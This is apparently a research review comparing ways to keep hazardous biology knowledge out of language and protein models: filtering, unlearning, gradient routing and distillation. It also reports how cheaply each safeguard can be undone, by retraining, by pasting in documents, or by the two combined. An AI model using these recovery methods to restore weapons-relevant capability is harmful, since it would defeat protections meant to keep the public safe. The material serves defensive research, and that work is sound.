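In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report that after 50 further training steps on a small set of related viruses, the model predicted sequences from the excluded type about as well as harmless sequences from its original training data. This took less than an hour on one H100, which would cost under $4 at Maiwald and colleagues' rate.

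Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found a much weaker effect. They trained Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 human-infecting viruses and tested it on 12 others. Its median perplexity on those 12 fell from 3.83 to 3.55. Random guessing among DNA's four letters gives a perplexity of 4, so Evo 2 was close to guessing both before and after. Training on viruses that infect bacteria had already brought the figure down to 3.73, and the difference between 3.73 and 3.55 was not statistically significant. On the 110 training genomes, perplexity fell to 2.16, which suggests that the model mostly memorised them.

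Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. The virus was not in the model's training data. They measured how often a model ranks an escape mutation above a non-escape mutation, so guessing scores 0.5. The retrained model scored 0.59, compared with 0.8 for an existing specialised tool. They had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have limited its performance, and they did not test its ability to write new sequences.

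The teams tested recovery differently, which explains part of the disagreement. Wei and colleagues tested a type of virus closely related to the training examples, while Black and colleagues spread both their training and test viruses across many families. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), the paper behind Wei and colleagues' post, calls Evo 2 a controlled baseline because its developers deliberately excluded these viruses' genomes from its training data. But neither team had a version trained on those genomes, so nobody can say what share of the lost ability came back.

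Wei and colleagues also make the stronger claim that some of the knowledge was never gone. Without any retraining, they could use Evo 2's internal signals to predict the effects of viral mutations about as well as ESM-2, an unfiltered protein model. But ESM-2 is a weak standard because it does relatively poorly on viral proteins, as Maiwald and colleagues note. The correlation between Evo 2's predictions and the measured effects was only about 0.2, which Wei and colleagues themselves consider far too low for reliable misuse.

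### What proteins can say about text

Results from these biological models are only indirect evidence about language models. The biological models learn statistical patterns in strings of amino acids or DNA letters, and the tests measure how well they predict those strings. A language model that helps with a weapon would have to explain, plan and answer questions, and the relevant knowledge is spread across papers, textbooks and web pages.

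Filtering and recovery are also easier to study in proteins than in text, because public databases label each protein sequence with the organism it comes from. A developer can therefore remove viral proteins almost perfectly, and an attacker can find exactly what the developer removed. Text has no such labels, so filters miss some hazardous passages. Those passages would make relearning easier, but an attacker also has to work out which documents matter, which makes relearning harder. The protein experiments are most useful for the pattern across model sizes, because Maiwald and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered models at each size.

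### Why studies disagree about larger models

On this pattern, Maiwald and colleagues appear to contradict Rathi and Radford. Both compare the training needed for recovery with the original training:

relative cost = tokens needed for recovery / tokens used in pretraining

Rathi and Radford found that the relative cost fell as language models grew. Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose as protein models grew.

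Most of the disagreement probably comes from dividing the tokens needed for recovery by different amounts of original training. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so their largest model trained on about 30 times as much as their smallest. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens. Suppose that recovery takes ten times as many tokens in a model 30 times larger. As a share of original training, recovery would then fall to a third in Rathi and Radford's design but rise tenfold in Maiwald and colleagues'.

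The protein figures fit this explanation. Working back from the computing that Maiwald and colleagues report, recovery on the amino-acid task took roughly 0.3 to 0.4 billion tokens at 150 million weights and 0.8 to 1.3 billion at 3 billion weights. The model had grown 20-fold, but the tokens needed had grown only two- to fivefold. If the training text had grown in step with the models, the relative cost would have fallen here too. (This is a rough comparison, because a different amount of pretraining would also have changed how far behind the filtered models were.)

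Larger models did not recover from fewer tokens, contrary to what Maiwald and colleagues had expected. They learned faster at each step, but filtering had left them further behind.

An attacker's cost depends on the total computing needed to recover the knowledge, not on its share of the original training. Larger models need more computing even when the number of tokens barely changes, because each token takes more computing to process. On the amino-acid task, the cost of recovery rose roughly 30- to 80-fold from 150 million to 3 billion weights. Maiwald and colleagues think this cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it kept growing at that rate, retraining a protein model 100 times larger than their largest would cost roughly $10,000 to $70,000, but nobody has tested the trend anywhere near that size.

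In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the advantage of filtering over unlearning also grew with model size, at least up to 1.8 billion weights. As models got larger, the relative amount of further training needed to undo RMU fell faster than the amount needed to undo any kind of filtering.

### What tenfold resistance is worth

Training O'Brien and colleagues' models for 10,000 steps costs $50, so undoing a safeguard that fails after 300 steps costs about $1.50. Filtering raised that to more than $50, over 30 times as much. For a model of this size, the cost of computing would still stop almost nobody who seriously wanted the knowledge.

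The need for suitable data is a more important difference. Wikipedia articles were enough to undo circuit breaking, whereas the filtered models improved only when trained on text about the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting such data to be an attacker's main obstacle. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and suggest that collecting good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. That would be hundreds of times the price of the computing.

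This estimate could be too high, because the $200,000 also paid for exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The papers came from PubMed, a public database, so much of the expense was for expert judgement about what to include. The estimate could also be too low, because truly hazardous material may be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. O'Brien and colleagues say it is not well understood how the effort spent on a dataset affects the success of training on it. For proteins, the relevant sequences are mostly public, so an attacker would have almost no difficulty getting the data. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the most sensitive biological data as well as filtering it.

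Lack of skill also stops some attackers, as Maiwald and colleagues note, but it gives filtering little advantage over unlearning. Undoing either one requires the ability to fine-tune a language model, and running 10,000 steps instead of 300 takes longer but requires hardly any more expertise.

The data requirement probably works best against the people who most need a model's help. Someone who depends on the model for basic facts about a pathogen would struggle to judge which papers to train it on. A state weapons programme with its own scientists would have little trouble choosing them. But once someone with the skill to retrain a model publishes the result, anyone can download it without any data, skill or money. An attacker who already has the right documents may not need to retrain the model, because a filtered model can still use information in its prompt.

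## Acting during training, or retraining a cleaned model

Filtering works only as well as the classifier that finds the hazardous text. Unlearning needs very little labelled text, but it leaves the knowledge in the weights. Three newer approaches try to avoid these weaknesses. One adds a form of unlearning to the pretraining of a filtered model. Another keeps the hazardous text but steers what the model learns from it into weights that the developer can delete. The last applies unlearning to a finished model and then trains a fresh network to copy the result.

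### Training against the removed text

In their method DETER, Glarou and Jaggi used some of the documents caught by a filter as a "forget set", examples of text the model should predict badly, whereas an ordinary filter discards what it catches. Medicine again stood in for hazardous knowledge. They ranked web pages by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, which held 20% of the corpus's tokens. They used the most medical quarter of the removed text as the forget set.

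Most of the training is ordinary pretraining on the text that remains. Each step changes the weights θ slightly to lower the prediction error L, the average of −log p:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ; kept text)

Here η is the learning rate, and the gradient ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest. Every 50 steps, the training program also takes one step in the opposite sense on a batch of removed text:

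θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L(θ; removed medical text)

The constant c, which sets the strength of this suppression, was 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest. One extra step in every 50 adds about 2% to the computation.

The second rule is gradient ascent, which can ruin a model when a developer applies it after training. During pretraining, 50 ordinary steps follow each gradient ascent step and presumably repair most of the damage, although the model still does worse at biology, the closest subject. Glarou and Jaggi also tried six other objectives in a model with 113 million weights, such as pushing it to give every token the same probability. Plain gradient ascent offered the best balance between resistance and general ability.

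Real training programs adjust each gradient using a running record of earlier ones. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate records for pretraining and suppression. When the two shared a record in the 113-million-weight model, the suppression looked far stronger, with the loss on medical papers rising by 11 instead of 0.5. But as with RMU, the large initial effect didn't last. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of an attack, and the model was no harder to retrain.

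To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on papers from the PubMed database until it predicted other PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took. They applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, so the RMU column shows the two defences together.

| Model size | Document filter | Token removal | Document filter and RMU | DETER |
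|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold for the smallest model to twentyfold for the largest, even though the suppression was weaker at the largest size. The trend is encouraging, but it rests on one pretraining run per size, and nobody has tried the method on a model with more than 1.03 billion weights.

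The amounts of text remain tiny. The largest model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, or 20.6 billion in total:

- After filtering alone, recovery took 0.10 million ÷ 20.6 billion ≈ 0.0005% of the pretraining tokens.
- With DETER, it took 2.09 million ÷ 20.6 billion ≈ 0.010%.

The computing needed to undo DETER would take one H100 chip about 40 seconds and cost about four cents at the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume for their protein models.

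The filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on PubMed after training on about a novel's worth of text, which is too little to have taught it much medicine. It probably learned mostly what journal papers look like. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine from educational web pages and wasn't used to journal papers either, so its performance on them was easy to match. The models' answers to medical questions support this explanation. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens, well past the point where the model had recovered on PubMed. The DETER model was still worse at medical questions than the model with only a document filter, though by then it was no worse than the one with token removal.

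Glarou and Jaggi also leave open why DETER works. The model may contain less medical knowledge than a filtered one, which still learns some medicine from the pages the filter misses. Or the suppression may have left the weights in a state that makes medicine hard to learn, as Rosati and colleagues' SpecDef does on purpose. In the second case, the model might still be vulnerable to attacks other than fine-tuning, the only kind they tested.

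### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, reserves some weights for the subject the developer wants to remove, whereas DETER lets every weight be used for every subject. The model trains on the hazardous text, but the training program blocks most of the resulting changes to the other weights. Before release, the developer deletes the reserved weights.

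Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. In each layer of a 254-million-weight model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads, the parts that bring in information from other tokens, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. The update for each weight θᵢ is then

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · mᵢ · ∂L/∂θᵢ

where mᵢ is 0 if the text belongs to the unwanted subject and the weight is not a reserved one, and 1 otherwise. The training program treats text in three ways, depending on its label:

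- With text labelled as the unwanted subject, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- With text labelled as harmless, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- With unlabelled text, the whole network makes the prediction and all the weights can change.

Cloud and colleagues' original version blocks the signals that pass backwards through the network during training, which also distorts the updates to other weights. Masking only the final update to each weight avoids this distortion. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, this method preserved more general ability and removed more knowledge of the unwanted subject than the original version.

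### Coping with wrong labels

If the developer can label the hazardous text, filtering it out seems simpler than training on it and then deleting what the model learned. The main argument for routing is that it still works when many labels are missing.

Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned to predict some virology text, they also help to predict virology text that nobody labelled. That leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so those weights learn less from the unlabelled text. In one demonstration, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single number in the internal signals of a 303-million-weight model. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

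Shilov and colleagues measured how much gets past the reserved weights. They trained a 64-million-weight model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, leaving 20% of it unlabelled. After deleting the reserved weights, they worked out how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to do equally well:

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabelled Spanish tokens = 965,000 / 144 million ≈ 0.7%

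For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because a model learns normally from every document the filter misses. Leakage under the training-time method also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. If that trend continued, it would resolve the concern that a large model might learn a dangerous skill from a few missed documents, but the models tested are thousands of times smaller than the ones that raise this concern. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English.

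Roland and colleagues also tried routing in their test with half the labels hidden, where filtering had nearly stopped working. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each of the four restricted subjects to every layer. With the modules removed, the model was as good at those subjects as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through its training, while the filtered model was as good as one 85% of the way through. Its general performance was slightly worse. Routing did clearly better than filtering but was still far from removing the subjects.

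These experiments hid labels at random, so the labelled examples were a fair sample of the whole subject. A real classifier is more likely to miss a particular kind of document, such as informal forum posts. Cloud and colleagues tested something closer to this problem in a 0.7-billion-weight model, routing only 20 common words and word pieces related to virology. They deleted the reserved part, repaired the model with a little general text and then retrained it on two papers from WMDP's biology collection. Its loss on other papers from the collection was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 on general web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation barely changed the result. This suggests that the reserved weights held knowledge of virology beyond those few words. But retraining on two papers is a very mild attack, and the experiment had no filtered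 model for comparison.

Routing has little advantage over filtering when the labels are complete. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment with a 28-million-weight model, filtering resisted retraining best when every unwanted story was labelled. Routing did better only when some labels were missing, and it made the model worse at the other stories.

### How routing compares with filtering on Wikipedia

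Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from their 254-million-weight model, which they trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They used Wikipedia's automatic topic labels, so the labelling mistakes were real. A weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

After selective gradient masking, the model predicted biology articles about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1% of the compute. The equivalent was 5% for a model trained with the weak filter and 4% for one trained with the strict filter. Masking therefore removed more biology knowledge than either filter, but on general subjects it set the model back by the equivalent of about 5% of its training compute.

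The extra removal did not make the model harder to retrain than the strictly filtered one. The researchers trained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it matched the unfiltered model on biology:

| Safeguard | Biology tokens needed for recovery |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

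Masking outperformed the strict filter for the first 150 of 350 steps, but not after that. Masking's sevenfold advantage over RMU is good evidence that deleting the reserved weights removes most of the knowledge instead of hiding it. A developer who can do without the neighbouring subjects would get the same resistance to retraining from a filter.

These filtered models needed more than 800 times as much text as Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model, although they were only a quarter of its size. The tests probably explain most of the difference. Here the unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of biology articles used for testing, so a filtered model had to learn real biology to catch up. The 92 million tokens amount to about two-thirds of all the biology in the corpus. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the learning rate that restored each model fastest. Methods therefore can't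 be ranked reliably by token counts from different studies. DETER's twentyfold gain over filtering is a fairer measure because both figures come from the same test. Even ratios from a single study depend on the set-up, since Rathi and Radford found that token removal took nearly nine times as much text to undo as document filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of about two.

### A restricted and an unrestricted model from one run

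A filtered model never learns the subject, so a developer who also wants a version for vaccine researchers has to train another model. With routing, one training run can produce both versions. The developer keeps the reserved weights in the version for approved users and deletes them from the version for everyone else. The developer of an open-weight model would publish only the version without those weights.

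For a company that hosts its models, this would separate the versions more firmly than classifiers do. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share all their weights, so the restrictions on Fable depend on safeguards outside the model. A routed model could serve ordinary users with its biology weights switched off, and no prompt could switch them back on. Someone who stole the complete file would still get those weights along with the rest of the model.

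The unrestricted version may perform poorly, however. With full masking, Shilov and colleagues' model was only about as good at biology, even before they deleted anything, as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. A few dozen units per layer can't learn as much as the whole network. Letting biology text update some of the shared weights made the unrestricted version much better, and deletion still removed a good deal of biology knowledge from the restricted one.

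Roland and colleagues handle the same trade-off by making some updates random. In their main experiment, with 800-million-weight models, text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's module and updates the shared weights half the time, at random. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 possible versions. The researchers compared five of these with five separately filtered models. The two sets performed similarly on both the permitted and the forbidden subjects, but the single run used a fifth of the training compute. The restricted versions also resisted a short attack (about half a million tokens per subject) roughly as well as the filtered models did.

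In a simpler method, Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered text, froze it, and then trained a small adapter for each restricted subject. With complete labels, this matched filtering about as closely as GRAM did. It fell behind GRAM when the researchers switched on several adapters at once, and with half the labels missing it was no better than filtering. A developer who trusts its labels and needs only one restricted subject may therefore have little reason to choose routing.

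GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion weights. No one has tested routing for removing knowledge on larger models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used routing in models with up to 32 billion weights, but to confine unwanted behaviour to adapters during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The original weights are frozen in that method, so knowledge from pretraining would stay in them. Roland and colleagues also don't know how post-training would affect their modules. It could spread a restricted subject back into the shared weights.

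### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

DETER and routing both have to begin before the model is finished. Distillation can start from a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues first apply an ordinary unlearning method. They then use the unlearned model as a teacher for a student, a network of the same design that starts from random weights. At each position in a text, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token v:

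loss = Σᵥ p_teacher(v) · log(p_teacher(v) / p_student(v))

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

The removal lasts longer because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. Unlearning can leave knowledge in the teacher's weights, but the student can't learn that knowledge if it no longer affects the outputs. This is why the copy that started from random weights was so slow to relearn Korean in Lee and colleagues' two-language experiment.

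Distillation also avoids the need to label the whole corpus, because only the short unlearning step needs labelled text. If a Korean page turns up in the student's training data, the student learns the teacher's predictions, which are useless if the unlearning succeeded, rather than the actual next words it would learn in ordinary pretraining.

Lee and colleagues tested this on models with 100 million weights, using three unlearning methods. They then attacked the models with up to 500 steps of further training at several learning rates. Under the most successful attack, the students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

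The student copies any unwanted ability that the teacher still shows. In an experiment on removing multiplication and division, a method that makes the model maximally uncertain left it with 1.3% accuracy on those problems and 80% on addition and subtraction. RMU left it with 6.8% and 62%, respectively. Distillation after RMU also improved resistance to retraining, but by less than distillation after the first method.

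### What distillation costs in computing

Training a student from scratch means paying for something close to a second pretraining run. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

new weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise

Distillation then repairs the damage. When α is 0, nothing changes. When α and β are both 1, the network is completely random, as in full distillation. A larger α makes the removal last longer, but the repair also takes longer. For Korean, even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, while for arithmetic the benefits began at about 0.55.

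Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computing. But they measure computing in training steps, and the teacher must also make predictions at every distillation step. A teacher of the same size adds about a third to the computing for each step. This raises the range to roughly 80–107%, so most of the saving disappears unless the developer has stored the teacher's predictions in advance. These figures also exclude the computing used to train the original model. UNDO still needs fewer labels, which could matter more for a subject that is hard to recognise.

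Companies often distil large models by training small, cheap ones on their outputs. For a developer who already planned to do this, applying unlearning to the large model first would add very little to the cost.

The largest model Lee and colleagues used was Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model with about 2 billion weights, which they tested on WMDP. UNDO made both RMU and the uncertainty method more resistant to retraining in biology and cybersecurity. But it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its pretraining did.

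They also set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which shrank every weight by a quarter and added no noise. The test therefore supports the less compute-intensive version at 2 billion weights, while the evidence for distilling into an entirely new network still comes from models with 100 million.

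## Knowledge supplied by documents, tools or reasoning

Filtering, unlearning and routing all change what a model's weights contain. But a model also uses the text in its prompt, which can include facts missing from its weights. A user can paste in a scientific paper, or a search tool can fetch one. A capable model may also be able to work out some missing facts from related ones.

### The same questions with and without the source

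O'Brien and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which the user already has the right document. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts in WMDP's collection of hazard-related biology papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They tested the models twice, once with only the questions and once with the abstracts in the prompt.

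When given the abstracts, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights, but the models could still find answers in a passage, because models learn that skill from all kinds of text. The filtered models did badly once the researchers added circuit breaking, even though the prompt contained the answers. Circuit breaking disrupts a model's internal response to text on the subject, including abstracts pasted into the prompt.

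Other unlearning methods can have the same effect, which is a defect for most purposes. In an example from *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025), models that had unlearned facts about a geology writer were given a passage that placed her childhood in Karachi. The model treated with NPO gave Tokyo instead, and the one treated with RMU produced meaningless repeated syllables. The paper proposes "context-aware" versions of these methods, which let a model use supplied text about a subject it has unlearned. For weapons knowledge, a developer might prefer that the model remain unable to use such text.

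### Combining the attacks

Filtering and circuit breaking complement each other because they fail against different attacks. Filtering withstands further training far better than circuit breaking, which a little training undoes, but only circuit breaking stops the model from using a document that someone supplies. A person who can only type into a hosted model can't retrain it, so neither weakness helps them if the model has both defences. However, the model may also fail to summarise a virology paper for a vaccine researcher.

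Combining filtering with circuit breaking isn't enough to protect an open-weight model. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested held when they trained the model further and then supplied the abstracts. The further training probably removes the circuit breaking, and the abstracts then provide what the filter took out.

This weakens what had looked like the best feature of filtering: an attacker needs a large, well-chosen set of documents to train the knowledge back in. An attacker who supplies documents in the prompt needs only those relevant to the question. The training step may not need any biology papers either, since training on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking in the same study.

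The test was easy, however. Each answer was in a single short abstract, and each question had about four options. Combining twenty papers into a workable plan is much harder, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model that can find an answer in one abstract might well fail at it.

### The argument that general science is enough

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues made the general argument in *UnUnlearning* (2024), before anyone had run this test. They assumed perfect unlearning, which gives the same result as never training on the material, so their argument applies equally to a perfect filter.

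They illustrate it with animals. Suppose a model knows six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped thing that gallops is a zebra. A developer who wants to forbid tigers can delete the concept of a tiger, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras. Anyone can describe a big, striped cat in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. Deleting "big" and "striped" as well would prevent this, but the model would no longer understand zebras.

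A model that knows enough chemistry to help a student may know enough to work out something dangerous. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will always need to check prompts and answers too, and they expect those checks to be imperfect because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context.

The argument is convincing about knowledge supplied to the model, and O'Brien and colleagues' experiment supports it, but it is less convincing about knowledge the model has to derive. The tiger in the example is just a combination of features the model already has. In much of virology, by contrast, people learned by experiment which mutation has which effect, and neither a model nor a scientist could deduce that from a definition. Humans did work all of this out starting from general science, as a defender of the argument could point out, but they had laboratories and were often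 wrong at first.

The disagreement is partly about what kind of knowledge is missing. Good reasoning might replace a missing document when general principles determine the answer, but if the answer is a measured fact, the model needs the measurement or a source that reports it.

### Experiments on missing facts

A filter can remove every explicit statement of a fact and still leave hints about it in many other documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can put such hints together. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it without examples in the prompt or intermediate reasoning steps. Models trained only on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs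 could define the function that connected them. The ability was unreliable, though, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

The Paris result is impressive but narrow, because the model had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to recognise it. A model with a thorough gap in its biology would have nothing to recognise. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) tested something closer to the real concern, which is whether models can combine separately learned facts into a new one. The models did this poorly, although the same reasoning was easy for them when the facts were in the prompt.

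Both papers are from 2024 and used the models of that time. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They made models with 4 to 12 billion weights unlearn 20 famous algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, one at a time. They then set programming problems that a model could solve within the time limit only by finding something about as efficient as the missing algorithm. The model could run code, submit a solution, get feedback on what had gone wrong and try again. For each algorithm, it had 128 attempts without hints, 128 with a general hint and 128 with a step-by-step explanation in words.

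The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. The number in brackets is how many of the 20 algorithms the model recovered at least once.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% (6) | 13.3% (9) | 46.6% (16) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% (10) | 38.8% (13) | 72.5% (20) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% (11) | 40.5% (14) | 73.2% (20) |

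Before unlearning, the two stronger models could solve nearly all the problems, but there were nine algorithms that no model ever recovered without hints. Feedback helped Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeed more often but did not change the number of algorithms it recovered, even when the feedback came from a stronger model.

Some of the successes may have come from memory rather than reinvention. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning may leave knowledge behind, and they treat the recovery rates as a rough upper limit on the models' ability to reinvent algorithms. For example, Gemma recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in 88% of attempts without a hint, but it was also the algorithm that all three models had forgotten least thoroughly.

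The limit is only rough, because unlearning can also damage a model's reasoning. Gemma's score on a mathematics exam fell from 82% to 53% after it unlearned the Hungarian algorithm and to 46% after it unlearned another of the nine algorithms, so its failures on those two are weak evidence. But Qwen3-4B-Thinking failed on the same nine algorithms while keeping nearly all of its mathematical ability, so damaged reasoning can't fully explain the failures.

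In a further experiment, the researchers stopped models from writing the algorithms' names, without changing the models' weights. Success rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points across four models, two of which had around 30 billion weights. Names seem to help a model retrieve related knowledge. If so, a filter that removes a subject's vocabulary might offer some protection even when related knowledge survives, though nobody has tested this for biology.

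These failures do not show a limit on AI in general. The models that had to reinvent algorithms were small, and Zhao and colleagues mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has found algorithms better than the best human-designed ones on some tasks. However, reinvention is unusually easy to attempt in computer science because a model can test an idea by running it, whereas in biology it would usually have to wait for someone to do an experiment.

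### What a filtered model can pick up elsewhere

Models may retain some knowledge after unlearning, so models never trained on the subject make a cleaner test. *Introducing talkie* describes language models trained only on text from before 1931, which should know nothing about computer programming. The models solved some problems on a standard Python test when given a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples in the prompt and 100 tries at each problem.

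In one case, the model was given a function that encoded text by shifting each letter five places, and had to decode the text. It copied the function and changed the plus sign to a minus. This is a small step, but it required the model to understand what the code did and how to reverse it. Some post-1930 text may have slipped into the training data, a persistent problem for models of this kind, which makes the result less certain.

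For biology, the closest measurement comes from the protein models of Maiwald and colleagues. As the filtered models grew larger, their predictions about viral mutations improved 36% as much as the unfiltered models' did, though the true figure could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. General knowledge of proteins therefore filled part of the gap left by filtering. In the two largest sizes, filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of viral fitness. This fits the idea that a model can recover what follows from general principles, since the same physics holds proteins together in viruses and everything else.

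Protein models are only indirect evidence, though. No study described here has measured whether a language model can reconstruct weapons-related biology after filtering, and the experiments on cities, algorithms and Python affect only how plausible such reconstruction is.

### Search tools

With search, the user would not have to find the document. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the version of OpenAI's gpt-oss with about 120 billion weights as capable as possible in biology. They trained it to alternate between reasoning and web browsing, because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. On tests run with SecureBio, the trained model did about as well as OpenAI's o3, although the developers had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

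This result shows that the model became quite capable despite the filtering, but not how much browsing made up for the filter, because the filter was mild and the training added biology questions and expert data as well as browsing. Measuring browsing's contribution would require testing otherwise identical filtered and unfiltered models, each with and without search.

Wallace and colleagues also had many copies of the model answer the same question and took the most common answer, but this didn't raise scores on tests of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Voting can correct occasional slips but not supply a fact that all the copies lack. The result also doesn't show how much a model could gain from longer reasoning, for which voting is a weak substitute.

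In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford warn about the few examples that a filter misses, and they apply the same warning to examples that a capable model finds with a search tool. They still think filtering would be useful, because a model that has to work everything out would do so in a long written chain of reasoning, which would give a classifier much more evidence than a short question would.

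That reply works only if the model actually writes down its reasoning and somebody reads it. A company can monitor its own service this way, but nobody monitors a copy running on an attacker's computer.

### Can't people search for themselves?

In a footnote to a 2025 paper, O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a model with a search tool would probably give an attacker little extra help, since the attacker could use the same tool without the model.

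This is a reasonable point about looking things up, and it fits their own test well, because they had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract. Someone who has the abstract doesn't need the model. If an attacker wanted only a fact from a known paper, a filtered model with search would add almost nothing.

People rarely need only isolated facts. Someone planning a difficult project has to find the few papers that matter, understand their terminology, notice where they disagree and work out what to do when a step fails. A search engine returns the papers and leaves the rest to the reader. A model with enough general scientific knowledge can do some of that work, even on a subject missing from its training data. Counting only the facts a model provides leaves out this help.

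Kyle O'Brien, one of the paper's two lead researchers, withdrew the 2025 argument in autumn 2026. He said he had been thinking of models as chatbots and had not anticipated what came next. He gave his own work as a counterexample. He knows how to program, so by that argument an AI that programs should be of little use to him, but he gets enormous help from a group of Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock.

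One researcher's experience with software doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain in biology. Agents can write and run code by themselves, but they can't do most laboratory work, so they probably help less where practical skill is the obstacle. Still, the example shows that being able to do something without a model doesn't mean that the model adds little.

O'Brien now thinks filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because an attacker can train the model on the missing subject or supply the material in the prompt. He worries that his paper made filtering look better than it is, and that companies may treat filtering as a complete solution. He still accepts the paper's basic finding that filtering prevents a model from learning the material during its original training. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models become more capable.

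He thinks a robust safeguard would have to stop an open-weight model both from learning the dangerous subject and from reasoning about it when someone supplies the text. He believes this needs new science and can't come from scaling up existing methods, and he urges developers to invest in it now. The combined attack supports his main point, since it defeated the only defence in the study that had stopped models from using supplied text.

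Filtering may still slow down some attackers. A filtered model gives less guidance to a person who doesn't know which documents matter, at least until it can search well enough to identify them. How long that advantage lasts depends on how quickly open-weight models improve at research, so O'Brien's objection is more serious for future models than for the ones he tested.

### A restricted library for vetted users

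The same weakness can be useful to a company that hosts its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train one filtered model for all users and connect it to a database of dual-use material only when serving a trusted user. A vetted vaccine researcher could then ask about a pathogen, and the model would answer from papers retrieved from the database.

The provider could add or remove documents without retraining, and could cut off a user who abused the access. The scheme would give less protection if ordinary users could find the same documents through web search or paste them in, so the provider would still need classifiers for those routes. O'Brien and colleagues propose the idea but don't test it.

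It is also hard to reconcile with their advice to combine filtering and circuit breaking, because a circuit-broken model can't make proper use of the library. Circuit breaking could be applied only for the general public, since it works through added adapters that a host could in principle switch off for vetted users. Context-aware unlearning would suit the library better than ordinary unlearning, because the model must still be able to use what the library supplies.

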